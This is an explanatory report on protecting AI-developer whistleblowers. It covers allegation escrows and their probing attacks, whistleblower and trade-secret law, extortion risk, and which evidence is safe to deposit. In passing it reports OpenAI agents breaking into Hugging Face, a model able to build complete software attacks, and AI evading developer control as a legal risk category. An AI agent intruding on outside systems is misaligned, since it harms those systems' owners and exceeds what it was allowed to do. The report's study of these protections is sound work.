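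On average, the escrow raises the chance of investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, but nearly three-quarters of deposits never match. If release requires three complaints instead of two, 97.1% never match. With the other assumptions unchanged, the escrow does more harm than good once about 30% of people who would have complained directly choose to wait instead.

The simulation leaves out false complaints, which people may feel safer making if they won't be alone. Someone falsely accused years after the supposed events would have to rely on memory to answer a detailed, well-preserved statement. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting people who expect an accusation deposit their own account, but admit that this wouldn't help against a wholly invented story, because the accused wouldn't expect it. They also worry that authorities might stop taking lone complaints seriously, so that offenders would in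 effect be safe until a second person accused them.

Waiting for a second witness can cost a whistleblower money. The US False Claims Act pays people who sue over fraud for the government up to 30% of the money recovered, but only the first person to sue qualifies. Someone whose report is in escrow could lose the reward to a colleague who sues directly.

Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors turn a sealed complaint into a direct one at any time. They lean slightly toward barring withdrawals for the first year or two, because people might otherwise deposit a complaint just to see whether it matched and then withdraw it. They also want the escrow to be legally separate from the institution whose members use it.

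### An escrow with several custodians

A single intermediary knows who has accused whom, so a powerful person has good reason to bribe, hack or threaten it. In *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018) divide the job among several custodians, using threshold secret sharing so that only a majority acting together can read a report or identify its author.

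The first is registration, in which a future reporter proves who they are to a body such as an employer, a university or an independent identity checker. The reporter's software then creates a batch of one-time credentials, perhaps ten a year, and the custodians jointly certify them without seeing any of them whole. Ideally everyone registers when they join the organisation, because registering two days after an incident strongly suggests that someone plans to report it.

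To file a report, the reporter connects anonymously and presents an unused credential. The custodians can tell that it belongs to a registered person, but not which one. The reporter sends an encrypted account of what happened, gives each custodian a share of its key, and names the accused and the type of offence in a standard form. The reporter also chooses a threshold, the smallest number of matching reports, including their own, that can be revealed together.

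To find matches, the custodians jointly convert the name and offence type into a code. Identical entries produce identical codes, so the custodians can recognise a match without reading what either reporter entered. The offence type comes from a fixed list because the entries must match exactly.

When a group of matching reports is at least as large as every threshold within it, the custodians combine their shares and release the accounts and the authors' real names to a designated authority.

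Suppose three matching reports arrive with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5. The custodians release none of them, because the first reporter would accept a group of two, but the second wants three and the third wants five. Then a fourth report arrives with a threshold of 3. The reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3 now form a group large enough for all three reporters, so the custodians release them. The report with a threshold of 5 stays sealed because only four reports have arrived.

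Ayres and Unkovic had considered letting depositors choose their own thresholds but decided against it. They expected it to lead to fewer investigations, and thought it would be hard to explain why a report can stay sealed after its author's number has been reached, as happened to the first reporter in the example. Arun and colleagues reply that people have different needs. They suggest that a threshold of 50, or even 5,000, might better suit someone accusing an employer or a government of corruption, who may be little safer with one or two allies than alone. A threshold that high would reassure the reporter, but few accusations would reach it.

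### Fake reports

A guilty person can test an escrow by filing a fake report against themselves and waiting to see whether it matches. Arun and colleagues call this a probing attack and say that every allegation escrow is vulnerable to it. If the genuine reporter chose a threshold of two reports, the fake report also triggers release, leaving them as the only real accuser.

Their remedy is to make reporters accountable by tying every report to a real identity, so a match that exposes the genuine reporter to the authority also exposes the faker. A careful attacker might try to avoid this by giving the fake report a threshold of 1,000, so that it would never be revealed, and then bribing one custodian to disclose which reports it matched.

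To prevent this, the system sorts reports into buckets according to how many more matches they need, and custodians can compare only reports in the same bucket. In the example above, the reports with thresholds 2, 3 and 5 start in buckets 1, 2 and 4, so a bribed custodian can't tell that they match. The second report with a threshold of 3 goes into bucket 2 and matches the one already there. That pair now needs only one more report, so the custodians copy both to bucket 1, where they match the report with a threshold of 2, and all three are released. A fake report with a threshold of 1,000 would start in bucket 999, probably alone. To learn anything about a genuine report, the attacker has to run the same risk of exposure as its author.

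This protection makes it harder for honest reporters to withdraw a report. If they could withdraw it after the custodians had matched it, an attacker could do the same and leave no trace.

Accountability also deters only people who fear exposure, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. An organisation could ask a loyal employee to file the fake report and later call it an honest mistake. By then the authority would have the genuine reporter's name. The harm may be small if the authority is independent and discreet, but if it is the organisation's own compliance office, the organisation has identified the reporter.

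### What happened to Callisto

The best-known working example is Callisto, an American nonprofit that began offering an escrow for sexual assault reports on college campuses in 2015. Students could save a private, dated record, send it to their college, or have the college notified only if another student named the same person. Arun and colleagues cite early results showing that the service had reached 13 universities with more than 100,000 students, that survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't, and that the average delay before reporting had fallen from 11 months to four.

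Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* raised the fivefold figure to sixfold. Both figures compare survivors who visited the site with survivors who didn't, and people who are already thinking of reporting are more likely to visit. Suppose that out of 1,000 survivors, 100 will report regardless and 900 never will. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second visit the site, 50 of the 140 visitors report, or 36%. Of the 860 who don't visit, 50 report, or 6%. Visitors are then about six times as likely to report, even though the site hasn't changed anyone's decision. The shorter delay has a similar problem, since people who seek out such a site may have been readier to act anyway.

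By 2018, 10% of the records that students had entered for matching since Callisto's launch had found a match, as had 15% of those entered that year. At least 85% were still waiting, which is worse than the three-quarters in Ayres and Unkovic's simulation. Students clearly wanted the option, though, since they entered 30.1% of completed records for matching and sent only 13.7% to their college. Some of those who chose matching might otherwise have reported directly, but Callisto's figures can't show how many.

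Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* says Callisto ended its formal partnerships with universities in 2019 and began serving survivors directly. In Probable Causation's *spurring scalable innovation*, the economist Jennifer Doleac explains that universities didn't want to pay to learn how many of their students were being harmed, and that their lawyers thought not knowing carried less liability. Callisto now depends on donations. An AI developer that paid for its own staff's escrow would have the same reason to prefer that the escrow found nothing.

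The current service, Callisto Vault, dates from 2022. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026), it has been open since October 2023 to anyone with a .edu email address, which American colleges use. When two records name the same assailant, a counsellor contacts each survivor separately and explains the legal options, and the matter goes no further unless they agree. Ayres and Unkovic had preferred to forward matches to the authorities automatically, partly to discourage people from making a deposit just to find out who else had made one.

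Callisto's experience suggests that a human check is useful. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that assailants often enter their own social media details into the matching system, which is the probing attack in practice. The counsellor therefore first checks that each record is genuine. Callisto also stopped accepting attached documents after people uploaded terabytes of data to run up its costs.

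During the Vault's two-year pilot, 15% of entries found a match, according to Callisto. Callisto's *Our Impact* also reports that survivors in 49 states have opened accounts since the service expanded, and that some matches have involved three or more people. The escrow therefore does find witnesses who didn't know about one another, some of them on opposite coasts. These figures don't show whether the people it matched suffered less retaliation than they would have if they had reported alone. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger still cite the sixfold figure from 2018 as evidence of early success.

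### Psst and the Harvard protocol

Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, runs a similar service for people who work in technology. Psst's *Whistleblower Support Directory* describes its Safe as an escrow for non-public information of public interest, particularly about AI or unethical corporate practices. Ed Pierson, a Psst board member who raised concerns about Boeing's 737 MAX, believes a fuller picture of the company's problems might have come out earlier if he had been able to connect with other Boeing employees.

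According to Psst's *Safe*, people using the service can either ask for free legal help at once or deposit information and hear from Psst only if somebody else raises a similar concern. Deposits are encrypted, and depositors answer a few questions that help Psst's legal team decide whether to open them. Psst promises that "upcoming versions" will find patterns across encrypted deposits. For now, depositors have to trust its staff to recognise a match and to leave everything else closed.

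Psst's *Updates* lists press coverage but doesn't give the number of deposits or matches, so it doesn't show how often the second choice leads to anything.

In 2025 Psst worked with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab on software that would rely less on trust. Nora Trapp, an engineer at the lab, describes its Rendezvous Protocol, in which the reporter's device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst, can read it. The device then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. Each report carries two labels, the name of a company and a type of issue. When enough reports share both labels, the servers send their fragments to the recipient, who reassembles and decrypts the reports.

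Servers that conspired could rebuild only an encrypted report, and the recipient can't open a report until enough servers release their fragments. A report would open early only if the recipient colluded with enough of the servers, or if someone broke into all of them. The lab also explored running the matching on trusted hardware.

The protocol is a prototype with published code and a white paper on how an organisation like Psst could use it. Arun and colleagues also built a prototype, which they tested on up to nine servers around the world with a million reports already in the database.

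| System | Status | Who could open an unmatched report | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callisto Vault | In use | Its author | Callisto, at two |
| Psst's Safe | In use | Psst's legal team | Psst's staff, who judge whether concerns are similar |
| Rendezvous Protocol | Prototype | The recipient and enough servers, acting together | The recipient |
| Secure Allegation Escrows | Prototype | A majority of custodians, acting together | Each reporter |

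Matching reports about a company is harder than matching reports about a person. The Applied Social Media Lab gives "AI safety" as an example of an issue type. Under that label, an engineer who says managers falsified a test would match a colleague who thinks the company publishes too little research. Ayres and Unkovic raised the same problem earlier, with the example of a professor who threatens one student's grades to obtain sex and tells inappropriate jokes in another student's class. If the escrow releases both complaints, the student with the more serious complaint is almost as exposed as if nobody else had complained. Narrower labels would avoid these poor matches, but two people who had seen the same danger might then choose different labels and never match.

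### When only a few people know

An allegation escrow needs a second witness, and some of the most serious dangers at an AI developer may be known only to a handful of staff. Suppose a reporter makes a deposit and each of the other witnesses does so with probability 0.1, independently of the rest. With five witnesses in all, there are four others, so the chance of a match is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With fifty, it is 1 − 0.9⁴⁹, or 99%. Requiring a third report makes little difference in the large group but nearly rules out release in the small one:

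| Witnesses in all | Chance of release at two reports | Chance of release at three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 34% | 5% |
| 10 | 61% | 23% |
| 20 | 86% | 58% |
| 50 | 99% | 96% |

Large groups may do worse than this, because colleagues often become afraid at the same time. Suppose that half the time the other witnesses at the developer are all too afraid to make a deposit, and that otherwise each makes one with probability 0.2. The average probability is still 0.1, but the chance of a match falls from 99% to 50% with fifty witnesses, and only from 34% to 30% with five.

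Delay usually matters more for warnings of danger than for reports of past wrongdoing. A harassment complaint can still lead to an investigation a year later, but a warning about a model due for release next month will be of little use by then. If each witness's 10% chance is spread evenly over a year, the chance of a match within the first month is about 3% with five witnesses and 34% with fifty. The reporter could convert the deposit into a direct report before the release, as Ayres and Unkovic recommend, but would then be reporting alone.

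The escrow could also attract witnesses who would otherwise have spoken up. Suppose two people know about a problem, and use Ayres and Unkovic's figures for the share of witnesses who report directly and the share of silent witnesses who use the escrow. If half of those who would have reported directly wait instead, the chance that any authority hears about the problem falls from 19% to 13%.

Even a match offers less protection in a small team. If the developer learns that two of the five people who knew about a danger have reported it, each of the five has a 40% chance of being one of them, before anyone looks for further clues. In a group of fifty, the chance is 4%. A developer can also fire two people almost as easily as one, and an escrow imposes no penalty for doing so. Two consistent accounts are harder to discount as one employee's grudge, which may matter a great deal to a regulator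 or a court, but this helps only after the reports are out.

An escrow therefore suits a problem that many employees have seen separately, such as a company-wide habit of skipping safety tests. If only two people know about a danger, talking to a lawyer now, which is the first option in Psst's Safe, looks better than waiting on a 10% chance that the other person will also report it.

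## What may an AI developer's employee lawfully set aside as protection?

News emerged on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

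OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and any messages that have been deleted can't be used to prove or disprove that.

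*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives a different account for each of them. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's account involves no outsider. She says she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove that access, later clicked on a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

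Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was the way he communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard that he had lost the company's trust by talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers. OpenAI dismissed two of the researchers over conversations that were part of their jobs if they are right, or to protect its secrets if the company is right. Both sides could be describing the same messages, and nobody has published enough evidence to show which account is correct.

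On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a fireable offence. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested a reply by 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, took no position on the dismissals. Nolan quotes him as saying that the law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. He knows of no law that protects disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one. The same reasoning applies to giving a friend an insurance file.

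### Which disclosures does the law protect?

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits companies that train the largest AI models from punishing a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger that results from a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

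The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to prove it. The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025) objects in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this leaves out contractors, external auditors and most of a developer's staff, and that the threshold of 50 casualties invites expensive litigation.

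SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports a breach of its transparency rules, which partly answers the objection about the threshold. A large developer can be penalized for not following its own published safety framework, so an employee who reports that managers skipped a test the framework requires doesn't have to estimate how many people might die.

The protected recipients are the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, and a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Journalists, the public and evaluators such as METR are not protected recipients.

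SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to win with a pretext. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court that thought this only 60% likely would find for the employee. The court can also issue orders before trial, and an appeal doesn't suspend them.

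An employee who copies files may lose that advantage. SB 53 has no clause that permits copying, and a temporary order under it can't stop a developer from disciplining someone for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. The developer will say the copying was unrelated. Copying model weights would be worse still, because under SB 53 unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, is a critical safety incident if it results in death, injury or property damage.

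Staff whom SB 53 does not cover can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a public agency or to a superior. Unlike SB 53, however, section 1102.5 exempts an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a developer can describe much of its information as trade secrets.

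The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people than SB 53. Luskin notes that it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, set no threshold of deaths or financial damage, and require only that reports be made in good faith. It would protect reports to federal regulators, the US Attorney General, Congress and supervisors, and void agreements that force such disputes into private arbitration. Like SB 53, it has no provision entitling a whistleblower to take documents.

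The whistleblower bill is still only a proposal. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) urged Congress on 20 August to expand the current proposals. Four weeks later, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and there has been no report of the whistleblower bill passing since. Congress could also weaken existing protection. A draft bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would override state AI laws for three years, and SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it. It is unclear whether the final text of such a bill would affect employment protections.

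European law offers broader protection, at least on paper. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the union's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and people who have left. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, including the European AI Office, which opened a channel for such reports in November 2025. The report has to concern a breach of the law, but that can include a failure to manage systemic risks, which the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce.

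The directive also protects reporters from liability for acquiring the information they report, unless acquiring it was itself a crime. According to its preamble, this covers people who copy documents they can lawfully access, or take them off the premises, even when a contract forbids it. Hacking and trespass remain punishable. The protection applies only if the reporter had reasonable grounds to think that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, which would be hard to argue for model weights.

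The directive protects publication only if one of three conditions is met: the reporter has already gone to an authority and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases; the reporter reasonably believes that the public is in imminent or manifest danger; or reporting to an authority would probably bring retaliation or achieve little. An insurance file that publishes automatically would have to meet one of these conditions on the day it opened, and nobody can know when setting it up whether it will. An employee in San Francisco would also have difficulty using the directive, because courts in EU member states enforce it and can't readily reinstate somebody in California.

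| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who can use it | Protected recipients | Taking documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | No clause |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Proposed | Employees, former employees, contractors | Federal regulators, US Attorney General, Congress, supervisors | No clause |
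| Whistleblower directive (EU) | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Anyone with a work connection to the organisation | The company, authorities, the public under conditions | Protected unless the taking was itself a crime |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) (US) | In force | Any individual | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal | Protects disclosure, not unlawful access |

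### Disclosing a trade secret to a lawyer or an official

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights would normally qualify, and so might unpublished test results. Since 2016 a US federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), has given people who disclose trade secrets immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law if they meet two conditions. They must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, and do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

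The statute also covers documents filed in court under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can give the secret to a lawyer and use it in the case, as long as the filings stay sealed.

This is the best legal basis an American reporter has for giving confidential evidence to someone else, but the word "solely" excludes much of what people mean by whistleblower insurance. It covers a reporter who gives a lawyer papers to support a complaint to a regulator, but a reporter who also wants the papers to frighten the employer has a second purpose. Someone worried about a danger that breaks no law has no suspected violation to report, although SB 53 has made this less common by turning some safety promises into legal duties. Psst's lawyers can probably receive a trade secret in confidence, but a deposit meant to wait indefinitely for a second witness is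 less certain to count as made solely to report a violation.

The immunity covers only liability under trade secret law, so the employer can still sue for breach of contract. Under the statute, it also doesn't excuse acts that are otherwise illegal, such as accessing material by unauthorised means.

The immunity also doesn't always end a case early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee invoked the new immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the claim because the court didn't yet know what the documents contained or whether he meant to use them only to report wrongdoing. An employee with a good defence may therefore have to pay for months of litigation before a court accepts it.

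### How courts judge copied documents

When an employee copies an employer's documents to prove wrongdoing, American courts weigh the employee's reasons against the employer's interest in confidentiality. They have no single rule for these cases, and similar conduct can lead to different results.

Joyce Quinlan was a human resources executive at Curtiss-Wright, a New Jersey manufacturer, when the company promoted a man over her. She copied about 1,800 pages, including confidential personnel records, and gave them to the lawyers handling her sex discrimination claim. The company dismissed her after her lawyer used one of the documents, the man's performance appraisal, to question a witness. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the company could have dismissed her for taking the appraisal, but not for her lawyer's use of it in the case. The court restored a jury verdict in her favor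 worth more than $10 million.

The court told judges to consider how the employee got the document, what they did with it, how sensitive it was and whether the company had a clear confidentiality policy. Judges should also consider how much the disclosure disrupted the business, and why the employee copied the document instead of describing it so that a court could order its production. They should then balance the purposes of discrimination law against the employer's legitimate interests. Quinlan came across the appraisal in the ordinary course of her work and showed it only to her lawyers. An employee who also sent such a document to friends would have a weaker case.

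Kathy Niswander, who handled claims for Cincinnati Insurance from home, also gave documents only to her lawyers. They had asked her for papers relevant to an equal pay lawsuit she was taking part in. She had none about pay, so she sent customers' claim files, which she thought would help her remember incidents of retaliation. A federal appeals court upheld her dismissal in 2008. She had received the files legitimately, but they had nothing to do with unequal pay, and she could have written notes from memory without revealing customers' information.

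The California case closest to insurance files is *Erhart v. BofI*. Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at an internet bank in San Diego, reported suspected wrongdoing to regulators and sued the bank for retaliation. The bank countersued over confidential material he had copied, some of which he had sent to his mother, he said for safekeeping. In 2017 a federal judge let stand his defence that public policy protects whistleblowers from such claims, and left for trial whether what he took, and what he did with it, was reasonable in light of what he was reporting. A jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2022, seven years after he sued.

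The ruling let Erhart argue his case, but it doesn't make a relative a safe custodian. Every person and device that had received the material was examined in the bank's litigation. A stricter precedent, *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), also binds federal courts in California. An employee who suspected fraud against the government had copied almost 11 gigabytes of data shortly before leaving. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, called this "vast and indiscriminate" and held her liable for breaking her confidentiality agreement. It left open whether the law might protect someone who took only what a fraud claim reasonably required.

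An employee who wins a case against an employer can still be prosecuted for taking documents. New Jersey prosecutors charged Ivonne Saavedra, a school board employee, with theft and official misconduct after she took hundreds of confidential documents for her own employment case. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court let the charges stand but said she could raise her reasons as a defence at trial.

These decisions favour a reporter who takes a few relevant papers from ordinary work and gives them to a lawyer or regulator for a case already under way or expected. The owner of an insurance file tends to do nearly the opposite, collecting widely before any case exists and giving copies to people with no official role. Taking model weights is the hardest to justify under every legal test, because they are among a developer's most valuable secrets and seldom prove anything that a description, a log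 or a test result couldn't.

### When does a threat become extortion?

A whistleblower may lawfully send a regulator evidence of wrongdoing or ask for a pay rise, but offering to withhold the evidence in return for the rise may be a crime. Extortion, or blackmail, usually consists of combining a demand with a threat, even if each would be legal alone. It is generally no defence that the accusation is true.

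In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), California's Supreme Court held that a lawyer's letter to the dancer Michael Flatley was extortion as a matter of law. The lawyer had threatened to publicise a rape allegation, and to report other suspected offences to the authorities, unless Flatley paid a large sum. The letter was extortion whether or not the allegation was true. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 873, likewise makes it a crime to demand money or anything else of value in return for not informing on a violation of federal law.

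"Leave me alone or this comes out" is a less certain case of extortion, because the main federal statute requires an attempt to obtain property and the speaker may not want money. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had threatened to expose a government lawyer's alleged affair unless the lawyer recommended an investment. The recommendation was not property that one person could take from another, and neither is a promise to leave someone alone. A job is closer to property because it comes with a salary. In a 1956 case about a union, the Supreme Court held that forcing an employer to pay wages for unwanted work can count as extortion. A dismissed whistleblower who demands reinstatement therefore takes a larger legal risk than one who asks not to be followed or harassed.

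State law can reach further. California defines extortion as obtaining property "or other consideration" through fear, including fear of having a secret exposed, and it defines consideration as anything of value. A lawyer for the developer could argue that this includes continued employment. New York has a separate offence of coercion, which doesn't require property. It covers using threats to make people refrain from something they have a right to do, and a company often has a right to dismiss an employee. New York allows a defence for someone who threatened to bring a criminal charge they believed to be true, if their only purpose was to make the other side correct that wrong. This would help a whistleblower who insisted on a safety fix more than one who wanted personal protection.

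An employee can still threaten to use a legal right. Saying "withdraw the dismissal or I'll sue you for retaliation" is ordinary bargaining, because the threat is connected to the grievance and a court will decide it. In *Malin v. Singer* (2013), a California appeals court applied similar reasoning to a harsh letter in which a lawyer demanded a settlement and enclosed a draft complaint with embarrassing allegations about the recipient. The court found no extortion because the allegations were closely tied to the dispute. An insurance file of unrelated secrets lacks that connection.

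A sealed complaint that a regulator already has avoids the problem, because the reporter isn't offering silence in exchange for anything. A complaint under the False Claims Act, for example, stays under seal for at least 60 days while officials investigate, and the accused company doesn't see it. A reporter who uses an allegation escrow isn't demanding anything either.

Once an employee has filed a complaint, the deterrent to retaliation is the legal penalty for punishing someone who has reported. The complaint can't deter retaliation in the way a threat to publish might, because the developer can no longer buy silence. But a reporter who sues for retaliation normally has to show that the employer knew or suspected that a report existed. Complete secrecy therefore makes a later claim harder to prove, though it also keeps the developer from identifying the reporter. A reporter who tells the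 developer "I have reported this to the Attorney General" is stating a fact and giving it that knowledge. Adding "and I'll withdraw it if you keep me on" turns the statement into an offer of silence in exchange for keeping the job.

Some arrangements fall between the two. For example, a reporter might leave a complaint with a lawyer, to be filed with the Attorney General if the developer fires the reporter. If nobody tells the developer, there is no threat, but the danger goes unreported in the meantime. If the reporter tells the developer, a court may see an offer to keep the developer's secret in exchange for keeping the job. The lawyer may also be barred from telling the developer, because California's professional rules forbid lawyers to threaten criminal, administrative or disciplinary charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute.

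### What custodians risk

Custodians of an insurance file can face legal trouble even if they never open it. A developer that sues a reporter can subpoena anyone it believes holds relevant material, and so can a grand jury in a criminal case. Under US law a custodian can't refuse merely because the reporter asked for secrecy. The Fifth Amendment sometimes lets people refuse when handing over a document would incriminate them, but courts disagree about when it covers passwords. A custodian who deletes the archive to obstruct a federal investigation commits a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

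If threshold secret sharing requires three custodians to recover a secret, court orders against three are enough, and the reporter can't rely on friends to go to jail for contempt rather than comply. Custodians in other countries would slow the process, since the developer would need help from foreign courts. Under US trade secret law, the developer may also be able to get a court order to seize property without notice to the holder, which a judge can grant in extraordinary circumstances to prevent a secret from spreading. An archive due to open automatically would be a plausible case for such an order, although the seizure wouldn't affect uncontrolled copies.

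Automatic release can also make a court order harder to obey. Suppose a court orders the reporter not to disclose the payload, but a dead-man switch is set to publish it after three missed check-ins. The reporter now has to keep checking in or dismantle the switch, because a release after the order could lead to a contempt charge even if the reporter merely stopped checking in. If the release can't be cancelled, as with a time-lock puzzle that others already hold, the reporter may be unable to obey the order.

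Trade secret law can make custodians liable, as well as the person who took the material, if they acquire a secret when they know or have reason to know that someone obtained it improperly. A friend who receives an encrypted archive with no explanation may have a defence, but a letter from the developer's lawyers would put them on notice. The federal crime of trade secret theft also covers people who knowingly possess a stolen secret. However, prosecutors must prove that the person intended to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and a friend acting out of loyalty usually lacks that intent.

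Lawyers are the only private custodians named in § 1833(b), and they have a professional duty of confidentiality, but giving a document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Fisher v. United States* (1976) that if the authorities could have demanded papers from a client, they can also demand them from the client's lawyer. A client also loses the privilege by using a lawyer's services to commit a crime or fraud, so a whistleblower whose plan amounts to extortion could lose it for the conversations in which they made the plan.

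A lawyer also can't lawfully hide stolen goods for a client. In 1967 a federal court in Virginia suspended the lawyer Richard Ryder for 18 months after he moved a client's stolen cash and sawn-off shotgun into his own safe-deposit box. A lawyer who is offered model weights would have good reason to refuse them, or to insist on returning them. The Supreme Court decided in 1998 that attorney-client privilege generally survives the client's death, so a lawyer who is meant to release a payload after a reporter dies needs clear instructions from the reporter. Even then, the lawyer can't lawfully publish everything the reporter might have wanted published.

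Journalists have protections that a friend lacks. California shields them from contempt for refusing to reveal sources or unpublished material, though there is no equivalent federal statute. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that a radio host could not be punished for broadcasting an illegally recorded call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. The Court did not decide how this applies to trade secrets. A journalist who helps plan the taking of documents is in a different position from one who only receives them, and Assange pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included obtaining the documents.

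The EU directive protects "facilitators", people who confidentially help a whistleblower in a work-related context. A colleague or trade union representative who keeps a copy of a complaint could qualify, but a friend from outside work who holds part of a decryption key probably would not.

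## What could be deposited without copying model weights or hazardous findings?

Evidence of misconduct at an AI developer often fits on a few pages that would not help an attacker. In a hypothetical example from *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a routine safety test shows that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks if someone does a little work to get around its safeguards. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds protections that its staff think anyone could easily bypass, and publicly misrepresents the test results.

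To show that the company misled people, an investigator would need the real result, its date, the public statement and some sign that whoever approved the statement knew the result. None of this requires the model or the attacks it devised. The table ranks seven things that could be deposited, starting with the most dangerous.

| Payload | What it could prove | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model can do, if somebody can run it | Strangers can use the model without safeguards, permanently |
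| Attack method or biological result | That the danger is real | Helps someone cause the harm the reporter fears |
| Raw test logs | What the model did in each test | May include working attacks |
| Internal memos | Who knew of a danger, when, and what they decided | Trade secrets, embarrassment, sometimes technical know-how |
| Written statement | What the reporter is prepared to say | Exposes the reporter and anyone named |
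| List of where to find records | Nothing alone, but an investigator learns what to demand | Usually little |
| Commitment | That an exact document existed by a certain date | Almost none |

A memo in which a manager acknowledges the test result and approves the release anyway would be less dangerous to deposit than the weights, the attacks and the logs, and would prove more about the company's conduct than all of them combined.

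An attack method shows that a danger is real. A software attack becomes much less effective once everyone has installed a fix, but a method for making a pathogen more dangerous remains usable indefinitely.

Test logs mix useful evidence with hazardous material. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws and combine them into complete attacks. A full log of a successful test could therefore contain a working attack. A summary such as "the model completed eight of ten attacks" would preserve most of the evidence without revealing the method.

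Memos need some care too. A RAND report on protecting the know-how behind AI progress points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes it much harder to contain than weights. A memo about a flaw that would let thieves steal the weights is a hazardous finding until the developer fixes the flaw. But a reporter can often leave such details out. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer's testing process might be a trade secret while the result, such as a finding of substantial risk, might not be.

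A whistleblower could deposit a written statement without copying anything. The statement is only as convincing as its author, and a court may not admit it if the author isn't there to answer questions, but an investigator can still use it as a lead. A whistleblower could also deposit a list of records, giving a test's number, the date of the meeting that discussed it and the names of the people who attended, so that a regulator can demand the documents from the developer. New Jersey's Supreme Court raised this alternative to copying in Quinlan's case.

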